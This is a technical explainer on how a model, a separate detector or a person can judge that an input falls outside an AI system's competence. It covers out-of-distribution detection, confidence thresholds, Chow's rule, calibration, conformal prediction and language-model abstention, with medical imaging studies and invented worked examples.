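# Who should judge that an input is outside an AI system's competence: the model, a separate detector or a person

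## What it means for an input to be outside a system's competence

A machine-learning classifier gives an answer to whatever input it receives. A model built to find diseases in chest X-rays will return a diagnosis for a blurred scan, a scan of a knee or a holiday photograph, and the output may look like any other. The practical question is whether the model, a separate piece of software or a person should detect that such an answer is worthless. Research on the problem goes back at least to 1970, and much of the recent work concerns medicine, where an unnoticed error can delay treatment.

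A chest X-ray model may be given a scan showing a disease absent from its training. *CheXseen* (Shi, Malhi and colleagues, 2021) tested this case using CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest radiographs. The researchers trained a model only on scans that showed no disease or some of three common findings: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). They left out every scan with any of six other findings, including fractures and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). On 500 studies labelled by radiologists, the model did well when an unseen disease appeared together with a known one, but tended to report "no disease" when the unseen disease appeared alone.

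The drop in performance was modest. Given one healthy scan and one with only unseen diseases, the model rated the diseased scan as more suspicious with probability 0.937, compared with 0.957 for a model that had learned all the diseases. But the model has no output for "something else", so when it misses a fracture, the system reports the chest as healthy.

Competitions now test for this weakness. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a task in which the organisers withheld the labels of six findings, including goitre and scoliosis, and collected 505 scans that showed at least one of them. A later account, *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), says this task is much harder than the one on known findings because models must handle new diseases and new hospitals at once.

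### The three judges

The model, a separate detector or a person could catch a missed fracture. A separate detector usually checks inputs before they reach the model. An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different source or population than the training data, and *in-distribution* otherwise. An *OOD detector* scores how much an input differs from the training data and flags it if the score is above a threshold.

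The model can judge whether an input is outside its competence by giving each answer a *confidence score* and withholding the answer when the score is low. A confidence score is any number that ranks answers from least to most trustworthy. Withholding an answer is called *abstention*, or *deferral* if the case then goes to a person. A system uses *selective prediction* if it answers only the inputs whose scores pass a threshold.

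A *human gatekeeper* decides either whether to send a scan to the AI or whether to accept the AI's answer.

A judge's access to the model limits the information it can use. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) sorts software judges by how much they share with the model. A fully separate filter works with any model, so a hospital can add one to a product it already owns. But because the filter uses only the input, it cannot exploit the model's pattern of mistakes, and engineers typically use it only to catch novel inputs. A judge that also uses the model's output can catch inputs that are familiar but hard, if the model's confidence score is reliable. Training the model and its refusals together can do better still, but it requires detailed knowledge of the model and may require a new learning algorithm. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and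 Beam, 2021) noted that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An input is *outside a system's competence* when nobody can rely on the system for an acceptable answer to it, whether or not the input looks unusual. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is based on the assumption that a model does well on inputs like its training data and badly on the rest, which is only roughly true. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a nearly identical concept, "out-of-model-scope", as the inputs that a particular model gets wrong. This definition is a little more generous because it counts a lucky guess as within scope. Scope is specific to each model, so if a hospital replaces its network with a better one trained on the same scans, the set of wrong answers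 changes even though the training distribution does not.

Familiarity is also harder to define than it sounds. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs step by step, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and then 38%. Nothing in the photographs determines at which step they left the training distribution. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the usual definition of an out-of-distribution sample, a test sample from a different distribution, but also defines such samples as those "to which the model cannot or does not want to generalize". This second definition implicitly includes the model's competence.

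The chest X-ray experiment has the same difficulty. When Shi and colleagues put the scans of the six diseases back into training without their labels, the model's score on those diseases rose to 0.957, level with the fully taught model. The model had now been trained on images of the diseases but not on their names, so whether they still count as unseen depends on how "unseen" is defined.

Models can be right about unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs* (Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained on about 250,000 scans from five Indian cities, with all known tuberculosis cases removed. On two tuberculosis datasets, it ranked infected patients' scans as more abnormal than the others with probability 0.95 and 0.97. On COVID-19, also absent from training, the figures were only 0.68 and 0.65. These low figures are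 weak evidence of incompetence, because between a quarter and a third of the patients without COVID-19 had some other abnormality on the scan. The model was right to call those scans abnormal, but doing so lowered its score. Also, many COVID-19 patients have a normal X-ray.

The tuberculosis result depends on what the model had to answer. Guérin and colleagues point out that a model can never be right about a class missing from its list of answers. A model that had to name the disease therefore could not be right about an unknown one, but the Indian model only had to choose between "normal" and "abnormal", and "abnormal" is the correct answer for an unknown disease.

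Models can also be wrong about familiar inputs. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) examines a model that detects pneumothorax. Most of the positive scans in its data show a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model did far worse on patients without a drain than its overall score suggested. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) supports the explanation that such models partly learn to detect the drain. Pneumothorax models had performed differently on men and women, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data for drains.

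| | Answered rightly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar (in-distribution)** | Pneumothorax with a chest drain, as in most of the training cases | Pneumothorax without a drain |
| **Unfamiliar (OOD)** | Tuberculosis called "abnormal" by a model that never trained on it | A fracture called "no disease" by a model that never trained on fractures |

An OOD detector is meant to separate the rows of this table, but safety depends on the columns. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the common detectors do not even separate the rows reliably, because they measure whether the input produces unusual features inside the model or whether the model is unsure which of its labels to assign. A classifier for cats and dogs may label an aeroplane as one or the other with full confidence if the aeroplane shares whatever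 feature the classifier uses to distinguish them.

Engineers who work on automatic aircraft landing make similar distinctions. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) separate the conditions a system was designed for, the distribution of its training data and the scope of the model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) describe how a runway image can pass the usual checks even though the model has failed to pick out the features of the runway. The image may fall well within the intended conditions, and several models may agree on the answer.

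### Five kinds of problem input

A *corrupted or wrong-type input* is one the model should never have received. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, give the example of a chest CT slice sent to a model trained on X-rays. Any answer to it is meaningless. Such inputs are often sent through human error, and they are *far OOD*, meaning plainly different from the training data. Badly blurred or overexposed scans also belong here, although Hong and colleagues group them with equipment changes because a low-contrast X-ray keeps many familiar features and the model may still read it correctly.

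With a *new site or equipment*, the scan is of the right type and the disease is known, but the hospital, the machine or the patients have changed, as when a model trained on adults is given a child's X-ray. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half their predictive performance on radiographs from other hospitals. The problem can also be a badly placed threshold. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, giving each device its own threshold cut the number of mammograms the AI flagged by nearly a third. A trial of Google's mammography system at 12 British screening sites encountered a similar shift, and *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* concludes that the threshold needed recalibrating.

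The missed fracture is an example of an *unseen class*. Inputs from an unseen class are usually *near OOD*, meaning close to the training data. In this case, the scan resembles other chest X-rays except for a finding that the model has no label for.

An *ambiguous case* resembles the training data but is hard to classify. Hendrickx and colleagues describe regions where the classes overlap, so that patients with the same features can have different labels. More training data of the same sort will not help, because the input lacks the information needed to tell the classes apart. A good model should give such a case a low confidence score.

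The last kind is the *familiar-looking case that the model answers confidently and wrongly*, like the pneumothorax without a drain. Checking for unusual inputs or low confidence won't catch it. Average accuracy can hide a group of such cases. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy collapses on particular chest X-ray findings in models that take both images and text. Engineers often also list adversarial inputs, which are images that an attacker has altered imperceptibly to make a model fail. To a judge, a successful attack looks much like an ordinary confident error.

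The kinds can overlap, since a patient with an unseen disease may also lie under a new scanner.

### Which errors matter

A case matters when the answer is wrong, the error does harm and nobody else would have caught it. Many errors don't meet all three conditions. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* also reports poor performance on bone X-rays showing degenerative disease, but plays it down because such disease is rarely a surprise and seldom leads to rapid complications. The pneumothorax failure is more serious because the model does worst on patients without a drain. Patients with a drain are already under treatment, so those without one most need someone to find the problem.

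Whether anyone else would catch the error depends on the workflow. Nabulsi and colleagues simulated two. In one, the model only reordered the queue and a radiologist still read every scan, so an abnormality that the model missed was read later. In the other, the radiologist read only the scans that the model had not cleared, and the simulation counted the cleared ones as normal, so a missed abnormality became a *silent failure*, a wrong answer that no judge flags. A second reader is also a weaker safeguard than it appears if prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it.

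### How to measure a judge

*Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. Neither means much alone, since a system that answers one easy scan a day may have a selective risk of zero. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) add *generalised risk*, which is silent failures as a share of all inputs, including those the system withheld. Selective risk helps a patient judge how far to trust an answer they have received, while a hospital needs generalised risk to estimate how many silent failures to expect across all its scans.

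*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. If a system is calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, and a calibrated score may still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticises studies that treat calibration and this ability as the same thing without explaining why.

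*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures that ability to separate. It is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probabilities quoted above for the chest X-ray models are AUROCs. A "positive" case is an unfamiliar input in a test of OOD detection but a wrong answer in a test of error detection, so readers have to check which one is meant.

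Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) observe in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that a high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists but does not ensure that anyone can find it. When they tuned thresholds with F1, a standard measure of detection quality, the resulting judge rejected every input in 116 of 864 experiments.

*AURC*, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the selective risk averaged over all thresholds, and lower is better. Suppose a model ranks four answers by confidence and one is wrong. If the model ranks the wrong answer last, the error rates among the top one, two, three and four answers are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 0.06. If it ranks the wrong answer first, the error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.52.

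The penalty grows unevenly. Moving the error from last place to third adds 0.08, while moving it from second place to first adds 0.25. Traub and colleagues regard this as a flaw and average the generalised risk instead, so that every step adds the same penalty. In their benchmark of 13 confidence scores, this change substantially altered the rankings on five of six datasets. A clinic most concerned about confident errors might prefer the heavier penalty, but it should choose that weight deliberately.

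### A thousand invented scans

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital sends 1,000 scans to a model that must name the disease.

| Scans | Number | Answered rightly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 920 | 874 | 46 |
| From a new scanner | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Showing an unseen disease | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 914 | 86 |

With no judge, 8.6% of the answers are wrong. Suppose the hospital adds a perfect OOD detector, which flags the 80 unfamiliar scans and nothing else. It catches 40 of the 86 errors and discards 40 correct answers. Coverage falls to 92%, selective risk to 5% (46 of 920) and generalised risk to 4.6% (46 of 1,000). The detector's AUROC is 1, the maximum, for recognising unfamiliar scans, but 0.71 for recognising wrong answers. Guérin and colleagues tested the same idea experimentally, with a perfect detector and standard image datasets. A judge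 that flagged exactly the errors would withhold 86 scans, six more than the OOD detector, and let no wrong answer through.

Even with the same scans, the same model and a perfect detector, the result also depends on what the hospital counts as familiar. If it decides that the new scanner is close enough to the old one, the detector flags only the 30 scans with the unseen disease. The model is wrong on all 30, so the detector discards no correct answers, and the selective risk is 5.8%.

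Suppose next that the model attaches a confidence of 95% to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated on the familiar scans, where 874 of 920 answers (95%) are right. But its scores are useless for judging competence, because they are identical and so cannot rank the scans, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The model is somewhat overconfident over all 1,000 scans, with 91.4% of answers right, and all its answers on the 30 scans with the unseen disease are wrong.

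These figures count errors without measuring the harm they cause. If the 46 familiar errors mostly involve healed rib fractures, the OOD detector may have removed most of the danger. But if several involve untreated pneumothoraces in patients whose scans no radiologist will read that day, the detector has let the worst cases through, even though coverage and selective risk are the same in both cases.

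## How a classifier abstains on its own confidence

A classifier can abstain without an extra component. It already computes a score for each possible label, and a simple rule applied to those scores can determine whether it answers.

### From raw outputs to a decision

The last layer of a network produces one number per label, the *logit*. Logits can take any value, and a higher one means more support for the label. Suppose a chest X-ray model chooses between pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and no disease, and its logits for one scan are 4, 1 and 0.5. The *softmax* function converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

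p(label k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_k is the logit for label k, and K is the number of labels. For this scan the results are 92.6%, 4.6% and 2.8%. The usual confidence score is the largest, 92.6%. If the score passes the threshold, the system answers "pneumonia", and otherwise it abstains. Engineers normally choose the threshold to reach a target coverage or error rate on a *calibration set*, a collection of cases with known answers that they kept out of training.

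Other confidence scores can be computed from the same outputs. *Entropy* measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels, and is high when the model is unsure. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) prefer the gap between the two largest logits, because softmax scores depend on the overall scale of the logits. Doubling every logit doesn't change the model's answers, but it can change which inputs rank as most trustworthy.

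Softmax always makes the scores for the three labels add up to 1, even when the scan shows a fracture and "fracture" isn't one of the labels.

### Chow's rule

How high should the threshold be? Chow gave the standard answer in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let E be the cost of a wrong answer, R the cost of referring the case to a person, and p the probability that the model's answer is right. A right answer costs nothing. Answering then costs (1 − p) × E on average, and referring costs R. Answering is cheaper when

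(1 − p) × E < R, which is the same as p > 1 − R/E.

If an error is as bad as 20 referrals, R/E is 1/20 and the model should answer only when its confidence is above 95%. The threshold falls to 80% if an error is as bad as five referrals, and to 50% if it is as bad as two. At 50%, a model with only two labels would practically never abstain, because its top label always has at least half the probability.

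The rule is optimal if p is the true probability, but in practice developers plug in the model's estimate, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes. Suppose the model reports 97% confidence on each of 100 scans but is right on only 80 of them. If one error is as bad as 20 referrals, the rule puts the expected loss from answering each scan at 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 referrals. That is less than the one referral from abstaining, so the system answers all 100. Its 20 errors are as bad as 400 referrals, so the hospital would have been better off without the model, sending all 100 scans to a radiologist.

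A classifier can correctly decide whether to abstain even when its probabilities are wrong. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability lies. If the threshold is below 96%, a model that reports 99.9% when the true probability is 96% makes the same decision as one that reports 96%.

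*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probability estimates contain errors, a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A hospital has another reason to use separate thresholds, because some mistakes are worse than others. If a missed disease is 50 times as bad as a referral and a false alarm is five times as bad, the model should need 98% confidence to report "no disease" but only 80% to report a disease.

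### Repairing the score

*Temperature scaling* is the simplest fix. It divides every logit by the same number T, which engineers choose so that the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy on the calibration set. With T = 2, the logits in the example become 2, 0.5 and 0.25. The classifier still predicts pneumonia, but its confidence drops from 92.6% to 71.6%.

Temperature scaling can correct a model that states 97% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, which makes Chow's rule usable. But when there are two labels, it never changes how the model ranks its answers by confidence, so a confident error still ranks above a hesitant right answer and AURC stays the same. With more labels the ranking can change, but it may not improve.

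*Monte Carlo dropout* uses a new signal, the variation in the network's outputs when it runs on the same scan many times. The outputs vary because dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, stays on when the model is in use. A large spread suggests that the answer depends on details of the network that the training data did not determine.

An *ensemble* does something similar by averaging the probabilities from several networks, each trained separately from a different random starting point. Averaging can hide disagreement. If three of five networks give pneumonia 99% and the other two give it 1%, the average is about 60%, the same as if all five had given 60%. Some systems therefore measure how far the members differ as well. Ensembles protect less well against errors that the members share. Five networks trained on the same scans may all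 learn to look for the chest drain instead of the pneumothorax.

*DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) compared these repairs on medical scans, with detailed results for six datasets. Monte Carlo dropout had a worse AURC than an ensemble of five networks on five of the six. Isotonic and beta recalibration left the ensemble's AURC unchanged on three datasets and changed it by at most 0.0005 on the others, as expected of methods that mostly preserve the ranking.

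The researchers' own method trains a small extra network to predict when the ensemble is wrong. Over twelve datasets, it cut AURC by 68% on average compared with the standard ensemble. This gain is hard to interpret, partly because the extra network receives two numbers, the highest averaged probability and the entropy of the averaged probabilities, and in a task with two labels each determines the other. Some of the test sets were also very small. On head CT scans, AURC fell from 0.0334 to 0.0089, but the published percentages fit a test set of 30 scans. On a set of that size, both systems failed to defer two wrong answers, and the new method deferred two scans in total while the standard ensemble deferred five.

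Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, question whether a classifier should abstain when it is unsure of its answer. If a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer, "no cancer" is probably right, but the doctor needs to know the 30%, and an ordinary selective classifier would tend to withhold it. Their system instead abstains when the probability itself is unreliable. A separate selector learns to recognise such cases from artificially altered scans, and on several tasks it reduced calibration error by 18 to 25% relative to standard methods. How well it works under a real change depends on whether the alterations resemble that change.

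### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network becomes more certain, rather than less, as inputs become stranger.

A ReLU network is built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. It divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If all of an input's values are multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the input eventually stays in one region. From there, each logit changes linearly with the factor, and the gap between any two logits grows without limit unless their slopes are equal. As the gaps grow, the softmax confidence approaches 100%.

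In a toy case with one input x and two labels, confidence rises quickly as x grows. If the logits are 2x and x, the gap between them is x. Confidence is 73% at x = 1, 99.3% at x = 5 and 99.995% at x = 10, regardless of where the training data lie. Temperature scaling divides the gap by a constant, which only delays the rise because the gap still grows with x. A confidence threshold also fails to reject inputs with large x, even when they are far from the training data.

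Pixel values have a maximum, so nobody can scale up an image forever, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not apply directly to images. They could still construct noise images on which ordinary networks were highly confident. The theorem also does not explain the missed fracture, because that scan lies close to the training data.

Researchers have found ways to stop the effect by changing the network, though a hospital that has bought a finished model cannot use them. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every label equal probability on noise images, which also lowered confidence on unrelated photographs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that outscores the original ones when an input is far enough from the training data.

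### What conformal prediction guarantees

Unlike the repairs so far, *conformal prediction* guarantees an error rate, and it works with any model, however poor. It produces a list of labels instead of a single answer, and the list contains the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

The procedure starts with calibration cases, say 99 scans with known diagnoses. For each scan, the engineer computes a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label, so a high score means the model did badly. The engineer then sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.7, the system lists every label for a new scan that scores 0.7 or less, which means a probability of at least 30%.

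If the new scan is the same sort of case as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the correct label is on the list. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a bad model produces longer lists.

A natural way to abstain is to answer when the list has one label and defer when it has several. The scan with 92.6% for pneumonia would get an answer, and one with 50% for pneumonia and 45% for fluid would go to a radiologist. But the 90% guarantee applies to all the lists together. If 60 of 100 scans get a single label and all ten misses fall among those 60, one in six of the system's answers is wrong, and the guarantee still holds.

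The guarantee applies to the overall rate, so it doesn't hold for each individual patient. If the lists are right for 95% of 900 patients with a common form of a disease and for 45% of 100 patients with a rare form, the overall rate is 90%.

Later work extends the idea beyond lists. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes *conformal risk control*, which uses calibration data to keep the expected value of a chosen loss below a limit. The loss must be bounded and must only rise or only fall as the engineer raises the setting. If the loss penalises both errors and abstentions, the method could give selective prediction its own guarantee.

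The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the new cases in with the calibration cases should make no statistical difference. A new scanner breaks this assumption. If the model now gives the correct label a probability below 30% on a quarter of the scans, the lists contain the correct label only 75% of the time, and the procedure does not reveal this. If a disease is missing from the model's labels, no list can be right. The guarantee therefore fails for the inputs that a judge of competence most needs to catch.

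Fisch and colleagues note that corrections exist if one knows something about how the new population differs from the old. But *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from earlier hardness results that a guarantee against arbitrary change requires either assumptions about the structure of the problem or a system that sometimes declines to act. It credits PQ learning, a 2020 framework, with showing that abstention makes such a guarantee possible. PQ learning also needs a sample of unlabelled inputs from the new population. A hospital could collect one after replacing its scanner, but not for a single odd scan.

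### Which conditions lose in intensive care

Even without a change of hospital, abstention can work well for some diseases and badly for others. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested this on records from intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The models predicted which of 25 conditions each patient had. The main model combined a chest X-ray with measurements over time from the patient's electronic record, and the researchers trained it five times from different random starts.

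For each condition, they deferred the patients with the highest entropy and computed AUROC on those who remained, then averaged the results over all thresholds. If the model defers the right patients, this figure should be higher than the ordinary AUROC. It was lower for 15 of the 25 conditions, and lower on average (0.705 against 0.739).

| Condition | Share of training cases | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, after deferral |
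|---|---|---|---|
| Acute cerebrovascular disease (mainly stroke) | 8% | 0.856 | 0.560 |
| Diabetes with complications | 12% | 0.855 | 0.676 |
| Other upper respiratory disease | 6% | 0.649 | 0.532 |
| Pleurisy or pneumothorax | 10% | 0.663 | 0.574 |
| Respiratory failure | 28% | 0.817 | 0.872 |
| Disorders of lipid metabolism | 41% | 0.696 | 0.766 |

Deferral improved results for every condition present in more than 23% of the training cases and worsened them for every rarer one, except disorders of the heart's electrical conduction, where they barely changed. The score for stroke also fell from 0.90 to about 0.6 in each of two other models with different designs.

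Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the losses to miscalibration that differs by class. Overall calibration looked excellent, with an average gap of about 2 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, but the gap was 49 points among patients who had the condition. The 49-point figure overstates the problem. For example, gastrointestinal bleeding affects 7% of the training cases. A model that gave every patient a 7% chance of bleeding would be well calibrated, yet among the patients who were bleeding it would be 93% confident in "no" and always wrong, a gap of 93 points. The actual gap for bleeding was 90 points, and much of it may mean only that the model could not tell who was bleeding.

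A more mechanical explanation for the fall in AUROC is that entropy peaks at a probability of 50%, and when a condition is rare, a model seldom predicts a probability much higher than that. The patients with the highest predicted risk therefore also have the highest entropy, and the model defers them first. The remaining patients all have a low predicted risk, which gives the model little basis for ranking them.

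If so, the stroke result is less alarming than a drop from 0.856 to 0.560 suggests. Deferral only removes answers, so it cannot add silent failures, and sending the most suspicious cases to a doctor is useful. But staff may treat a case the model kept as one it has cleared. The study did not measure this risk, since it was retrospective and involved no clinicians' decisions. It also used data from only one hospital.

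Temperature scaling left the average after deferral at 0.705. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised it to 0.764, although the gains varied greatly by condition and were rarely statistically significant. The extra weight also worsened overall calibration.

### Which patients benefit least

Abstention can also widen the gap between groups of patients with the same disease. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) examined five datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading cue. One was a set of 156,848 chest X-rays used to detect fluid around the lungs. As with the pneumothorax models, the misleading cue was the drainage tube, which untreated patients lack.

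On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models answered fewer cases, but accuracy for the worst-performing group often did not. On the X-rays, that group's accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, it fell steadily. On a language task, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered half the cases, while the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%. Measuring confidence with Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

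Abstention lowers a group's accuracy when the model withholds a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. Suppose a model is right about 55 of 100 untreated patients, but 40 of those right answers are hesitant, while only 10 of the 45 wrong ones are. If it withholds the 50 hesitant answers, 15 right and 35 wrong ones remain, and accuracy drops from 55% to 30%. For a broad family of symmetric distributions of confidence, Jones and colleagues proved that as the model abstains more, its accuracy on a group rises steadily if it started above 50% and falls steadily if it started below.

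The best remedy they found was to train models to perform about equally well on every group before letting them abstain. Abstention then improved accuracy for all the groups. This method requires knowing each training example's group, but a hospital may not have recorded whether each X-ray shows a tube.

Later studies found similar problems outside medicine. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), abstaining on uncertain cases improved income prediction overall, but false-negative rates still differed by up to 0.4 between white men and Black women. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) reports that abstention lowered the error rate without making outcomes more balanced between demographic groups.

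A classifier can also abstain more often for some groups than for others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups, so their cases go to a person more often. Whether this disadvantages them depends on how long they wait and how good the human decision is.

### When the new cases come from elsewhere

Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, trained a network to distinguish follicular lymphoma from a benign enlargement of the lymph node that looks similar. They collected slides of 378 lymph nodes, 197 with the lymphoma and 181 with the benign condition. The network estimated its confidence with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same image through the network several times with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary.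 With one threshold for both diagnoses, the network set aside the 36% of test cases with the most variable outputs and classified all the remaining cases correctly. With a separate threshold for each diagnosis, it reached the same accuracy after setting aside only 23%. The study also shows that a change of laboratory can affect the confidence score.

The researchers then trained networks only on slides from their own centre in Toulouse and tested them on slides that other centres had prepared. AUROC was 1.0 on the internal validation slides and between 0.63 and 0.69 on the external ones. A single threshold on the dropout score rejected at most 10% of the internal cases and over half of the external ones.

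On the external slides that the network still accepted, its accuracy was 63% to 69%, no better than on the full external set. A laboratory could use the score to detect that something about the batch had changed, but not to identify which slides the network would get wrong. A laboratory that saw its rejection rate jump from 10% to 50% would have good reason to stop using the system. If it only deferred the rejected half, about a third of the diagnoses it reported for the other half would be wrong. Syrykh and colleagues suggest using the score before deployment, to collect unfamiliar slides for further training.

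*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) finds the same weakness with other models and kinds of change. It compares selective classifiers with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The tests included photographs with five levels of artificial corruption and cancer slides from a hospital that had not supplied training data. As the change became more severe, the classifiers fell further behind the ideal.

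In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests large models for satellite imagery, withholding the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy on clean images. The gain shrank to zero as the images became more degraded, and for the most overconfident models, withholding those answers ended up lowering accuracy.

Confidence may also stay about the same when evidence is missing. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that the confidence of Google's Gemini changed only modestly when it was given a third as many frames from each video.

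Better scores can recover part of the loss. Liang and colleagues found their logit gap more reliable than softmax scores under moderate shifts. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* also describes a 2025 study by Heng and Soh, who obtained more robust abstention by combining the logits with a measure of how far an input lies from the training data, information that softmax probabilities do not provide.

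## How language models decide not to answer

The classifiers described so far choose from a fixed list of labels, so an engineer can at least check which diseases the list leaves out. A large language model has no such list; it generates its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and users can ask it about any subject. Its training text is so broad that checking whether a question falls inside the training distribution seldom helps.

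A question is usually outside a language model's competence because a fact is missing or the question is faulty. In the simplest case, the answer exists but the model never learned it, though another model may have. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes six other cases. The dosage question below comes from that paper, and the other examples are invented.

| Kind of question | Example |
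|---|---|
| Answer unknown | What will be the commonest cause of death in 2150? |
| False premise | Why does insulin raise blood sugar? |
| Stale | Who is the health minister now? (The minister may have changed since training.) |
| Subjective | Is a longer life worth more pain? |
| Underspecified context | My dog was prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone. How much should I give her? (Her weight is missing.) |
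| Underspecified intent | What is the normal level? |

A classifier abstains when a rule outside the network withholds its output. A language model can also abstain in its reply, by writing "I don't know" or asking for missing information, such as a dog's weight. Such a reply is a string of tokens that the model may generate instead of an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues count any reply that avoids a direct answer as abstention, including one that points out a false premise. Developers can still set a threshold on a confidence score, but they first need a way to obtain that score.

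### Where a confidence score can come from

*Token probabilities* are the closest equivalent to a classifier's softmax score. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This is the probability of one particular wording, so it can understate the probability the model gives to the claim itself. Suppose a model gives 40% to "Canberra", 30% to "It is Canberra" and 20% to "The capital is Canberra". All three make the same claim, which has a total probability of 90%, but the most likely answer scores only 40%.

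Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because the answer is a single letter. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) could therefore apply conformal prediction to the letters as they would to a classifier's labels. They left OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of the study because the company does not release the probabilities.

Training can also make these probabilities less reliable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that learning to predict the next word tends to produce calibrated probabilities, but that a model that later learns to avoid falsehoods can be expected to lose that calibration. For example, a calibrated model that never learned someone's birthday spreads its probability over the calendar and picks a date, whereas a useful assistant would say that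 it doesn't know.

*Stated confidence* is simpler to obtain because the user just asks the model for it. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, researchers asked each of six models 2,000 medical questions and requested an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 for each. This works even when a company keeps the token probabilities private. But the model generates the number as text, and the number isn't guaranteed to track accuracy. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* cites research in which models expressed high confidence whether or not they were right. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite more hopeful work, in which larger models gave better-calibrated probabilities when prompted suitably.

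*Agreement between repeated samples* can indicate whether a model knows an answer, because invented details tend to vary. If a model gives three different birthdays in three attempts, it probably never learned the date. *Semantic entropy* refines this method by grouping the attempts by meaning before measuring how much they differ, so different wordings of the same answer don't count as disagreement.

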